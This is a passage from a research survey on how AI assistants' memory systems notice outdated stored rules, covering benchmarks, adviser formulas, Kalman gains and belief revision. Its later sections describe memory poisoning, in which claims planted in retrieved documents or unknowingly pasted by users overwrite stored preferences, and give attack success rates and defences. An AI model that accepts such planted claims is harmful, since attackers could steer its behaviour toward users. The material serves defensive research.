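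Even a correct link shows only that the system retrieved the rule. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) sets out criteria for judging from an agent's log whether a memory did harm, for example by sending the agent to the wrong place or causing it to lose work. Typing errors, missing tools and unrelated failures in the environment are not enough to show that it did. When results arrive only at the end of a task, *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) counts a failure against a note only if the agent also got stuck in a detectable loop. It gives each note at most one verdict per task, so that one long task isn't counted as twenty independent successes or failures.

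Missing results are also ambiguous. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide which facts to store. A stored fact that has not yet proved useful may be useless, or it may not have been needed yet. If the system discards the fact, it can't learn which. Suspending a rule creates the same problem, because the system gathers no evidence in the rule's favour unless it sometimes tries the rule again or tests it in the background.

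### Should one failed rule cast doubt on the others?

An assistant that discovers an outdated office address could doubt only the address, or it could suspect that the user has changed jobs and that other facts are outdated too. RegimeCouncil makes this choice with two "advisers", which are simple formulas, not language models:

1. The local adviser looks only at the latest paired score for the fact in question. It recommends using the fact if that score is positive. If the score is zero or negative, or if there is no score yet, it recommends withholding the fact.
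2. The global adviser adds up the latest 32 paired scores across all facts and recommends using the stored fact if the sum is positive.
3. When they disagree, a "governor" compares the results that each adviser's recommendations would have produced on the latest eight questions with known results. It follows the global adviser only if that adviser would have done strictly better. Otherwise it follows the local one.

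Suppose an assistant has stored a user's office address, line manager and expenses procedure, and all three helped when it last used them. The user then changes jobs. When the assistant doesn't use a stored fact, it searches recent emails, which now contain the correct answers. To keep the example short, the global adviser and the governor each use only the last two results, and every result arrives before the next question. Both advisers recommended using the stored facts just before the change.

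| Question | Local adviser | Global adviser | Governor's margin | Action | New paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office address | Use (last score +1) | Use (sum +2) | 0 | Use the fact; wrong answer | −1 |
| Line manager | Use (last score +1) | Withhold (sum 0) | 0 | Follow local; wrong answer | −1 |
| Expenses procedure | Use (last score +1) | Withhold (sum −2) | +1 | Follow global; right answer | −1 |

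The local adviser would have made a third mistake, because it had no bad result for the expenses procedure. The governor switched because the global adviser had been right about the line manager.

If the third question had been about the user's nut allergy, the same calculation would have withheld a fact that was still true, and the assistant might have suggested a dish with nuts. The margin would then return to zero and the governor would follow the local adviser again, but even one such mistake could be serious. The global adviser has no information about which facts are related, so a change of job counts as much against the stored allergy as against the stored name of the line manager. Pooling results by topic would reduce this problem.

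### Why the prompt is not enough, and neither is one adviser

Kang and colleagues proved that a system cannot solve this problem by examining the prompt more carefully. If the question and the stored record look the same whether the fact is current or outdated, any policy based only on the prompt must make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. The average loss is at least *p* × *q* × Δ, where *p* is the share of questions with this ambiguity, *q* is the share of those in the less common case, and Δ is the loss from a wrong choice. If half of all questions are ambiguous, 30% of those concern outdated facts, and each wrong choice loses one correct answer, the system loses at least 15 answers in 100. A larger model would have the same minimum loss, because the missing information is not in the prompt.

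Past results can provide that information. If 16 facts each change once, and every result is known before the same fact comes up again, the local adviser loses at most 32 answers in total, no matter how long it runs. The proof assumes that results arrive within a fixed time and that every paired score points in the right direction. The second assumption is unrealistic for language models because a single comparison often points in the wrong direction. The lower bound for prompt-based policies assumes that the prompt contains no clue to the fact's age, but many real assistants store dates.

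The researchers also constructed a case for each adviser in which it keeps failing. If three-quarters of questions concern a valid fact and the rest an outdated one, the last 32 scores sum to 24 − 8 = 16, so the global adviser recommends the outdated fact indefinitely. The local adviser fails when many valid facts each come up only once, because it withholds any fact that has no history. These cases prove that neither adviser is sufficient in every situation, but they do not show that such situations are common.

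### How well RegimeCouncil worked

The main tests used 16 questions, each with an old and an updated answer, from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. The researchers removed words such as "currently" and "previously" so that the text did not reveal which answer was valid. They asked each question 22 times, for a total of 352, and around the middle of the run they switched which answer was valid. The memory store caught up with changes only every 96 questions. The researchers ran two schedules, A and B, with two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4o.

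The table compares RegimeCouncil with whichever adviser did better in each run. This is a demanding standard, since nobody would know in advance which one to choose. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Run | Questions where the advisers disagreed | Accuracy on these: RegimeCouncil / better adviser | Gain on these | Gain over all 352 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
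| A, Qwen | 110 | 87.3% / 80.0% | 7.3 (0.0 to 10.9) | 2.3 (0.0 to 3.4) |
| A, GPT-4o | 134 | 84.3% / 79.1% | 5.2 (0.0 to 9.6) | 2.0 (0.0 to 3.4) |
| B, Qwen | 151 | 83.4% / 78.1% | 5.3 (−0.6 to 8.5) | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.0) |
| B, GPT-4o | 146 | 82.9% / 77.4% | 5.5 (−0.8 to 8.7) | 2.3 (−0.3 to 3.7) |

Every interval reaches or includes zero, so no single run is conclusive. Combining the four runs gives a gain of 5.1 points where the advisers disagreed (2.3 to 8.1) and 1.9 points overall (0.9 to 3.1). All four runs use the same 16 questions, which limits how far the result generalises.

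RegimeCouncil beat the better adviser in all 30 held-out settings, which contained 33,792 questions, by 0.6 to 18.1 points where the two advisers disagreed. The settings included real historical changes, with 120 facts from Wikidata and 100 questions from Wikipedia tables. Many settings reuse the same facts and stored model answers, so they are not 30 independent tests.

The benefit seems to come more from keeping both advisers than from how the system chooses between them. Following the adviser with the better recent record gave an average accuracy of 71.7% across the 30 settings, compared with 71.6% for RegimeCouncil, but RegimeCouncil made fewer harmful uses of outdated facts (707 against 746). Using the local adviser, and consulting the global one only when local evidence was missing or tied, averaged slightly higher, at 72.4%. But when groups of facts became outdated together, this local-first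 method's accuracy on disagreements was as low as 66.3%, compared with 94.2% for RegimeCouncil.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Long delays can reverse the gain. With 16 facts, RegimeCouncil's advantage where the advisers disagreed fell from 5.8 points at a delay of one question to −1.2 at eight and −24.4 at 96. As the delay grew, the local adviser withheld more facts because it lacked results. A variant that defers to the global adviser in those cases kept a 6.2-point advantage even at a delay of 96. Reversing 10% of the feedback labels also cut the median gain across the 30 settings from 7.3 points to 1.0.

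The method also depends on getting a usable answer without the stored fact. In the LongMemEval tests, the "no-memory" prompt still contained both the old and the new record, so the model could guess between them. A real assistant that withholds its only record of an address may have nothing to guess from. Both answers then fail, and the outdated address scores zero instead of −1. Preferences are even harder to test, because a user's rejection of a long draft doesn't show what they would have thought of a short one.

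Little of the advantage remains if the system can try only one answer. With inverse-propensity estimates, RegimeCouncil reached 68.9% and the local adviser alone reached 68.5%, with RegimeCouncil ahead in 18 of the 30 settings. One likely reason is that the local adviser uses only the latest estimate, and the sign of a single estimate depends on which answer the system happened to try.

RegimeCouncil can withhold an outdated fact, but it doesn't correct the record. When the researchers updated each stored fact before it came up again, always using the stored fact gave the right answer 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.6% for RegimeCouncil. It is therefore better to update facts promptly when the system can learn the new value. To find a replacement, the system has to compare the old rule with a specific alternative, as *COUNTERMEM* (2026) does for tasks such as database queries. If a query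 for people aged at least 18 wrongly excludes 18-year-olds, the system tries a corrected query on the same database and saves the correction only if the result improves. It also records when the correction applies, because a query for people over 18 should still exclude 18-year-olds.

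## Do current AI agents notice when a rule has gone out of date?

Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly with invented users whose circumstances changed over a long series of conversations. Most of the agents missed most of the changes that the user did not state outright. An agent can fail such a test in three ways:

1. It never stored the evidence of the change.
2. It stored the evidence but did not retrieve it when it mattered.
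3. It retrieved the evidence but did not use it.

Better note-taking can fix the first failure and better search can fix the second, but neither helps with the third. A wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

### A change that the user never states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark is about something else, and the assistant has to infer that the earlier memory no longer holds.

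The researchers' instructions for writing test questions include a model example of the second kind, which shows how an item works from start to finish:

1. The user tells the assistant that they love their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office.
2. In a later conversation, the user complains that a doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks.
3. The researchers place these two conversations among 48 unrelated ones. The whole history comes to about 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.
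4. They date the test questions so that the cast is still on.
5. They then put three questions to the assistant separately. The first is whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request for a new scenic cycling route to work, which wrongly assumes that the user can cycle. The third is how the user should get to a meeting at the office tomorrow, with no mention of the bike or the cast.

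To pass, the assistant has to recognise that the cycling memory may no longer hold, reject the false assumption in the second question, and recommend something like a taxi in the third. A language model marks the answers, and its marks matched human judges' 95.8% of the time.

Matching on similar wording misses this conflict. The first question shares "office" and "bike" with the old remark but no important word with the remark about the cast, so a search ranks the outdated memory first. The conflict can also be missed earlier, when the assistant stores the new remark and looks for old notes to update, because a search for notes about doctors and casts is unlikely to return one about commuting. Searching by meaning helps only partly, because it still favours texts on the same topic. Connecting the two remarks requires knowing that people with a leg in a cast cannot cycle, which is common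 knowledge but appears in neither remark.

The scoring also doesn't distinguish suspending a rule from deleting it. In this example, the cast will come off, so the assistant should suspend the cycling rule for a few weeks. An assistant that deleted the rule could pass all three questions and still give bad advice two months later.

The table shows results for selected systems, averaged over the two kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini, and the other rows are models that read the history directly.

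| System | Direct question | False assumption | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it, but it accepted the outdated assumption in 78% of the requests that contained one. This matters because users often build assumptions into their requests. Changes were also harder to detect when they followed indirectly from a new remark than when the remark directly replaced an old one. When asked directly about the memory, Gemini-3.1-pro scored 92% when both remarks concerned the same fact and 69% when they did not. The tested models date from early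 2026, except for GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024 and also underlies LightMem and CUPMem, so newer models may do better.

The models without a memory system had both remarks in their input. When the history was too long for a model, the researchers removed unrelated conversations and kept the two relevant ones. Their low scores therefore came from failing to use the evidence, and better storage or search would not have helped.

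### Missing, buried or ignored

LightMem had to find the evidence before answering, so its errors can have more than one cause. For the direct question, the new remark was among the 20 entries it retrieved in 77.5% of cases, and it still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 63 wrong, about 43 after retrieving the new remark and 20 without retrieving it. For the errors without the remark, the test does not show whether LightMem failed to store it or stored it but failed to retrieve it.

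The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It retrieved three old entries for comparison, and these included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory, and the old one ranked first for 88.2% of the direct questions.

CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, addresses this step. When a new remark arrives, it also searches areas of the user's life that the change might affect, such as commuting after an injury. A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the current state as unknown. Only entries that pass this review can be used as facts in later answers. The gain from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model is large, but CUPMem relies on a list of life areas that the researchers fixed in advance. It also did worse than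 Gemini-3.1-pro on everyday requests.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, went further in separating the causes. They created 12 simulated users, each with about 52 monthly conversations and 124 test questions, and tested six memory systems on three kinds of conflict:

- a real change, such as a new job, which should replace the old entry
- a false contradiction, such as a later mention of the wrong birthplace, which should not
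- a preference that depends on context, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, where both entries are right within their scope

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of questions for which the right memory was among the top three the system retrieved.

| System | Real change | False contradiction | Depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
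| A-Mem | 36 (52) | 26 (36) | 71 (81) |
| LangMem | 50 (78) | 19 (32) | 16 (20) |
| Letta | 40 (54) | 22 (42) | 84 (90) |
| MemOS | 38 (55) | 44 (57) | 84 (89) |
| Mem0 | 12 (20) | 19 (29) | 77 (82) |
| Memobase | 41 (59) | 42 (53) | 24 (30) |

Overall, most errors came from failing to retrieve the right memory. The main exception was LangMem after a real change, when it failed to retrieve the right memory for about 22% of questions and retrieved it but answered wrongly for roughly another 29%.

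The researchers also varied how many entries they counted as retrieved. Averaged over the three kinds of conflict, Letta had the right memory among its top two entries for 52% of questions and among its top five for 73%, so for the additional 21% the memory was stored but ranked below the top two. For Memobase's context-dependent preferences, counting more entries made no difference, so it had probably never stored the link between the preference and its context, or had stored it in a form that the search could not find.

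A correct answer is weak evidence that a system noticed a contradiction. When the researchers asked whether the history contained contradictory information, the best system recognised the contradiction in 25% of cases. Memobase recognised it in only 7%, although it correctly answered 42% of the questions about falsely contradicted facts. A system that answers correctly without noticing the contradiction has no reason to ask the user about it.

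### How the form of memory affects old preferences

When a user states a change plainly, simply replacing the old memory entry with the latest one works well. *TEPA* (2026) tests this with 300 questions about facts that had been explicitly updated. Replacing old entries gave 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% for only adding new ones. The paper's more elaborate method also scored 89.0%.

Replacing an older rule is riskier when the later statement is false or applies only in some situations. LangMem's results in MemConflict fit this pattern, since of the six systems it did best on real changes and worst, or tied for worst, on the other two kinds of conflict. This does not prove that overwriting was the cause, because the systems differ in many other ways. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests a memory system only on real changes could choose one that loses valid rules.

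*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares forms of memory in tasks where the agent has to act. The benchmark has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and the agent uses 66 tools to order deliveries, choose local services and arrange travel. The agent has to infer preferences from scattered conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews. Preferences may appear, disappear or change between tasks. An evaluator model checks the result against a list of requirements.

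Each agent worked with the full history, with notes that it wrote and revised itself, or with a search over stored records. The scores are average success rates over four attempts per task:

| Model | Full history | Own notes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.1, with extended reasoning | 39.4% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning | 45.6% | 42.7% | 42.4% |

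The same kind of memory helped some models and hurt others. Memory also affected consistency. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in all four attempts on 26.7% of tasks when it had the full history, but on only 20.7% when it had its own notes. These overall scores also depend on how well the agent uses its tools and infers preferences, so they don't measure how often it followed an outdated preference.

An agent may have to summarise a very long history, averaging about 400,000 tokens per user in the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built from social-media activity. In this benchmark, one contradictory event counts as noise, but a repeated pattern can mean that the user's preference has changed. Agents that maintained their own memory by repeatedly compressing the history tended to lose material from the middle. This storage failure could remove the evidence of a change that happened halfway through.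 Memory modules made the agents much more efficient, but they increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. Over-personalisation includes bringing up a user's interests too often or where they are irrelevant.

### When only the results change

In the tests so far, the evidence of change comes from what the user wrote or did. An agent may also have to infer a change from its own successes and failures. Psychologists study this ability with reversal learning, a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning.

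Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave such a game to three language models. In each of 250 rounds, the model chose between two planets and won or lost 100 coins. One planet paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, except for periods in between when both paid out 50% of the time. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet in at least seven of its last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds at the latest. The models were told that the better planet could change several times, and every prompt included all earlier choices and results.

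The models kept making the old choice. The table covers 200 runs per model of the version in which the odds changed in a fixed order.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old choice after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 |

After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time. The comparison with humans is rough because the human data come from a separate task. Switching after every second loss is also not necessarily the best strategy, since even the better planet loses 20% of the time. But DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 of the 250 rounds, while tossing a coin would have won 125 on average. GPT-5.2 won 120 and Gemini-3-Flash won 126. High scores are difficult because the odds change soon after a player settles on the better planet.

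Persistence increased when the order of the changes was random, but this is weaker evidence of rigidity. In the random version, the planet that had been better before a period of equal odds sometimes became the better choice again afterwards. Staying with that planet was then correct, but the published definition still counted it as persistence.

The researchers fitted learning models to the choices and found different causes. DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved as if losses barely changed its estimate of a planet's value. Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from wins and losses in the simpler of the two fitted models, but it kept very strictly to whichever planet it currently rated highest. The full record was in the prompt, so these are again failures to use evidence.

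Agents respond less rigidly to written claims. Memory systems accepted many misleading remarks in the CAPTURE test, and false contradictions caused many errors in MemConflict. Agents may therefore believe written claims too easily while reacting too slowly to repeated failures, though the tests used different systems and tasks.

### Rules from one episode or from several

An agent that writes rules for itself can save one after a single experience or wait until several experiences agree. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on simulated trading tasks based partly on real market data. The agent traded through three episodes with one market pattern, then two more after the pattern had changed. It could revise its saved rules after each episode.

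The researchers tested frozen copies of the rules on a hidden episode with the new pattern, once before the agent had seen the change and again after each of the two later episodes. They subtracted any improvement by an agent that saved nothing. In separate runs without a reversal, they measured how well the rules worked on unseen tasks. All figures use the benchmark's trading score.

| When the agent adopts a rule | Gain after one episode of the new pattern | Gain after two | Similar unseen tasks | Unseen tasks under altered conditions |
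|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a single episode | +0.47 | +0.72 | −0.46 | −0.17 |
| After several episodes agree | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

As one would expect, methods that drew rules from single episodes adapted faster to the change but did more harm on ordinary new tasks, probably because some of those rules reflected chance events. However, no method's adaptation gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The test also favours methods that learn quickly, because it includes only two episodes after the change, and a method that waits for episodes to agree could adopt a new rule only after the second.

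The researchers also switched off access to the saved rules during testing. On unseen tasks, the single-episode rules lowered the score by 0.21, and the rules that needed agreement raised it by 0.13. This comparison shows whether saved rules affect behaviour, but not whether an agent that fails to adapt never wrote the new rule or wrote it and then ignored it.

Lin and colleagues also studied agents that proposed several new versions of a written skill and then chose one. When each version had to pass checks for improvement and for lost abilities, harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%. But the agents also missed better versions in 16.5% of cases, up from none, so the checks made them safer mainly by making them change less often.

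### How far simulated users limit the results

Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an assistant raises a false alarm. An assistant that answered every question with "that may no longer be true" would pass the direct question and might well pass the question that contains a false assumption. CUPMem's high scores on these two questions could partly reflect a readiness to doubt old memories. MemConflict includes false contradictions, which partly test for this tendency, but nobody has reported CUPMem's results on them.

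Some invented changes are also less certain than the scoring assumes. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But a real user might be on holiday, so a good assistant would ask before changing the address.

Simulated conversations also always contain the evidence of a change. Human reviewers made sure that every relevant fact appeared explicitly in the MemConflict dialogues, but a real user with a broken leg may never mention it to an assistant. STALE may instead be harder than real use, because its scenarios exclude any change that the user announces, and many real users would simply write that they had moved. The failure rates are therefore not estimates of how often a commercial assistant misses a change.

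The social-media histories are closer to real behaviour because they come from pooled records of actual users. However, they cover only 30 days, and a language model wrote the accompanying conversations. They can capture a passing interest or the start of a new one, but few of the slow changes that make a year-old rule wrong.

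## How much should new evidence count against an old rule?

An assistant that notices a run of bad results has to decide how much to change the rule behind them. For rules about quantities, such as how long a report should be, statistics gives an exact answer under simple assumptions. New evidence should count for more if the user's preference changes quickly, and for less if individual results are noisy.

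### The Kalman gain

The Kalman filter, which navigation systems use to track aircraft and ships from imperfect measurements, moves an estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (observation − old estimate).

The fraction *K* is the Kalman gain. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write it as

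*K* = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*).

Here *w* is the variance of the old estimate, which measures how uncertain the system was about it. The drift variance, *v*, measures how far the true value is likely to have moved since the last observation. The noise variance, *s*, measures how widely single observations scatter around the true value.

Suppose an assistant estimates that a user prefers reports of 10 pages, and the estimate has a variance of 1. Individual requests vary around the user's preference with a variance of 9, so a typical request is about three pages off. The user then asks for four pages. If the preference does not drift, this request gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the estimate falls only to 9.4 pages. With a drift variance of 8, the weight is (1 + 8)/(1 + 8 + 9) = 0.5, and the estimate falls to 7 pages.

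The gap widens if the user keeps asking for four pages:

| Request | Weight without drift | Estimate without drift | Weight with drift | Estimate with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.4 pages | 0.50 | 7.0 pages |
| 2 | 0.09 | 8.9 pages | 0.58 | 5.3 pages |
| 3 | 0.08 | 8.5 pages | 0.60 | 4.5 pages |

Without drift, each observation makes the estimate more certain, so new evidence counts for less and less. Drift keeps making old evidence out of date, so the weight on new evidence settles at about 0.6.

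Drift also accumulates while the assistant observes nothing. If drift adds a variance of 0.5 per week, a request after one week gets a weight of 0.14, and the same request after 16 weeks gets 0.5. An assistant should therefore change a rule more readily if it has not tested the rule for months. The vote counters described earlier do not account for elapsed time.

In practice, the assistant has to estimate the drift and the noise from the results. Both make results less predictable, so they are easy to confuse, even though they call for opposite adjustments. Piray and Daw point out that the order of the results can help tell them apart, because drift makes consecutive results more alike and noise makes them less alike. Requests for 10, 9, 7, 5 and 4 pages look like drift, while requests for 10, 4, 11, 5 and 9 pages look like noise. But five requests are too few to be sure, and a system that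 underestimates the noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast.

The filter also assumes that preferences change gradually. A user who changes jobs may suddenly want something different, and the changepoint methods described earlier suit that case better.

### How people weigh new results

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust the weight of new evidence in this way. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a changeable phase of 170 rounds, the colour that was correct 80% of the time switched every 30 or 40 rounds. Half of the participants did the changeable phase first.

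The researchers then fitted a learning rate, the equivalent of *K*, to each person's choices. People gave new outcomes significantly more weight in the changeable phase. Their average rates were within one standard error of those of an ideal statistical learner playing the same game.

Later results are less consistent. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate rose from 0.39 when conditions never changed to 0.55 when they changed a little and 0.75 when they changed a lot. But *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal because some studies have found the opposite effect.

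People also seem to handle noise worse than change. Participants in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* learned faster when conditions changed more often, but extra noise did not reliably slow them down. When changes were rare, extra noise made them learn faster, perhaps because they mistook it for change.

*Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports that people have separate learning rates for wins and losses, and that each rate is higher when those outcomes are changeable. An assistant could likewise weigh acceptances and rejections separately. If a user accepts nearly every draft without reading it, another acceptance is weak evidence for the rule, but a rejection may still be informative.

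### Which of several rules should give way?

The Kalman gain applies to one quantity at a time, but a new fact can contradict several stored notes taken together. Suppose an assistant has noted that a manager approves every invoice above £5,000 and that all her approvals appear in the finance log. It then finds that the company paid an £8,000 invoice with no approval in the log. At least one of the notes must be wrong, but the invoice alone doesn't show which.

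Philosophers and computer scientists study this choice in belief-revision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes Peter Gärdenfors's proposal to rank beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation. When we have to give up a belief, we should give up the least entrenched one first. A scientist would normally doubt a single measurement before a law of nature, because the law explains far more. The assistant would probably give up the note about the log, since many other decisions depend on the approval rule.

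Entrenchment is therefore different from confidence. The ranking depends partly on how much else would be lost with a belief, so an assistant may be reluctant to give up a rule even if the evidence for it is modest. The ranking also shows only which of two notes to give up first, not how many unlogged invoices should be enough to overturn the approval rule.

In the best-known formal theory, the AGM model of 1985, an agent revises its beliefs by removing enough old ones that the rest don't contradict the new one, and then adding it. One standard requirement, Success, is that the agent always accepts the new information. Entrenchment therefore affects only which old beliefs the agent gives up, not whether it accepts the new one.

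Later versions drop this requirement in several ways:

- In *screened revision*, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a set of core beliefs.
- In *credibility-limited revision*, it accepts only inputs that belong to a set of credible claims.
- In *selective revision*, it may accept part of the input. An assistant could respond to "keep it short" by shortening today's report without changing the general rule.

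The standard AGM requirements for revision also allow an absurd overreaction, in which an agent discards all its other beliefs whenever new information contradicts one of them. Researchers have proposed further conditions that protect unrelated beliefs, so that correcting an office address does not erase a food preference.

Belief-revision theory also distinguishes learning more about an unchanged world, called revision, from learning that the world has changed, called updating. For example, an assistant might learn that the user's office is in Leeds, which contradicts the address it has stored. If the old address was always wrong, the assistant should also doubt the expense claims it prepared in January. If the user moved in March, those claims were correct. Storing each fact with the time when it was true lets the assistant distinguish the two cases.

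### Two simple policies and the cases that defeat them

Many systems avoid these questions by following a fixed policy. Some let a new claim replace whatever it contradicts. This works well for plainly stated changes of fact, as the earlier test of explicit updates showed. Others trust only claims that come directly from the user and reject those from documents, web pages and tools.

Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which the newest-wins policy fails. An assistant has recorded that a user wants detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only in team meetings. The sentence may also be sarcasm, or someone else may have planted it in a document. The policy treats all of these as a change of preference, so a stranger's document can overwrite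 six weeks of experience.

Checking the source helps if the planted claim is in a web page that the assistant retrieved. It fails if the user copies the claim into the conversation from someone else's document, because the claim is then in the user's own message. A strict source check also rejects true statements that reach the assistant indirectly, such as a new preference that the user recorded in a shared document.

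In the researchers' tests, newest-wins memory let through about half of the planted claims, regardless of how they arrived. The source check let through only 4.8% of planted claims in retrieved content but 43.6% of those that a user had unknowingly pasted in.

### Why time and source are not enough

Hossain and colleagues also proved that better settings cannot fully repair such policies. They considered every rule that uses only two facts about a new claim: how long ago the system last confirmed the old belief, and which channel the new claim came through. For any such rule, facing the most capable attacker within the assumptions of the proof,

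share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

The number δ measures how different genuine changes and planted claims look on those two facts when the attacker makes them look as similar as possible. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. When δ is 0, a rule that accepts 70% of genuine changes must also accept 70% of planted claims, so its two error rates, 30% of genuine changes rejected and 70% of planted claims accepted, add up to 100%.

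For a less extreme case, suppose that only the channel matters. Users state 80% of genuine changes directly, and the other 20% arrive through documents. Attackers get 30% of their claims into the user's channel and 70% into documents. The two distributions differ by 0.5, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50%. A rule that accepts only claims from the user's channel reaches that minimum, since it accepts 30% of planted claims and rejects 20% of genuine changes. If attackers learn to get 60% of their claims into the user's channel, the minimum rises to 80%, whatever the rule.

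The researchers compared the result with 480 matched pairs of simulated conversations, each with one conversation containing a genuine change and one containing a planted claim. The estimated difference in time and source between the two kinds was 0.335, which implies that the rates of accepting planted claims and rejecting genuine changes must add up to at least about 66.5%. The source check accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, a total of 66.4%, so it was already at the estimated minimum. This estimate is approximate because it covers only one style of attack and groups the times into eight ranges.

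A rule that also uses the conversation history can do better, because it can consider whether the user has switched back and forth before or has recently given other signs of the same change. A classifier with access to that history distinguished genuine changes from planted claims with 83.5% accuracy on held-out pairs, so its combined error was about 33%, half that of the source check. The proof also does not cover a system that can ask the user, because an answer adds information that was not in the record.

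### How CAPTURE decides

CAPTURE, a memory system that Hossain and colleagues described in a September 2026 preprint, uses this wider history. When a new message or document arrives, a small language model extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with its scope, expected duration, confidence and provenance. About seven in ten of these events contain no such claim. A second learned component, the gate, then chooses one of six actions.

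The table illustrates each action with the example of the user who wanted detailed technical explanations. The last column shows how often the gate chose that action in tests where it was correct.

| Action | New evidence that would justify it | Chosen when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | A sarcastic remark after one long answer | 82% |
| Add a new belief | A first request for examples in a particular programming language | 76% |
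| Narrow the old belief | A request for brevity in daily team meetings | 72% |
| Revise it | A statement that the user has become a manager and no longer reads code | 73% |
| Quarantine the claim | A sentence in a retrieved document about what the user wants | 78% |
| Ask the user | "Keep it shorter", with no sign of how long this should apply | 68% |

The gate sends a claim for human review when its probabilities are spread too evenly over the six actions. When it failed to send a claim that needed review, it most often quarantined the claim instead. This mistake is fairly safe because a quarantined claim cannot influence any answer. If other evidence confirms the claim, CAPTURE moves it into active memory. Otherwise, the claim's strength falls to 15% after 14 days and CAPTURE removes it.

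Active memory has three layers, and confidence fades at a different speed in each. After *t* days without confirmation, the remaining confidence is the original confidence multiplied by e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the layer's daily decay rate, apart from a factor that the gate learns.

| Layer | Typical content | γ per day | Left after 9 days | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The user's profession | 0.01 | 91% | 74% |
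| Contextual | The preferred style for one project | 0.1 | 41% | 5% |
| Temporary | The goal of today's session | 0.5 | 1% | Almost nothing |

The layers work like a simple form of entrenchment. Temporary beliefs fade on their own, but CAPTURE overwrites a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in the same session. The user who announces a move into management would therefore have to confirm it before CAPTURE replaced the old preference.

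The researchers chose the three decay rates by trying 27 combinations on their own data. When they let the system learn the rates, all three moved towards 0.08 and CAPTURE followed 3.1 percentage points fewer genuine changes. The chosen values may not suit other uses. For example, a preference that applies only to quarterly reports would lose nearly all its confidence between one quarter and the next if CAPTURE stored it as contextual. The test conversations had only 12 to 20 turns, with a typical gap of eight hours and a maximum of 14 days, so they provide little evidence about rules that matter once a quarter.

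### What CAPTURE gained in tests

The benchmark, D-PREFGUARD, consists of 2,400 simulated conversations with 480 invented users. Its five parts cover users who do not change, genuine changes, harmless but misleading remarks, planted claims, and requests that conflict with safety limits. The researchers set aside 480 conversations from 96 users for the final test. A different family of language models wrote these, which made it harder to succeed by learning the style of the training conversations.

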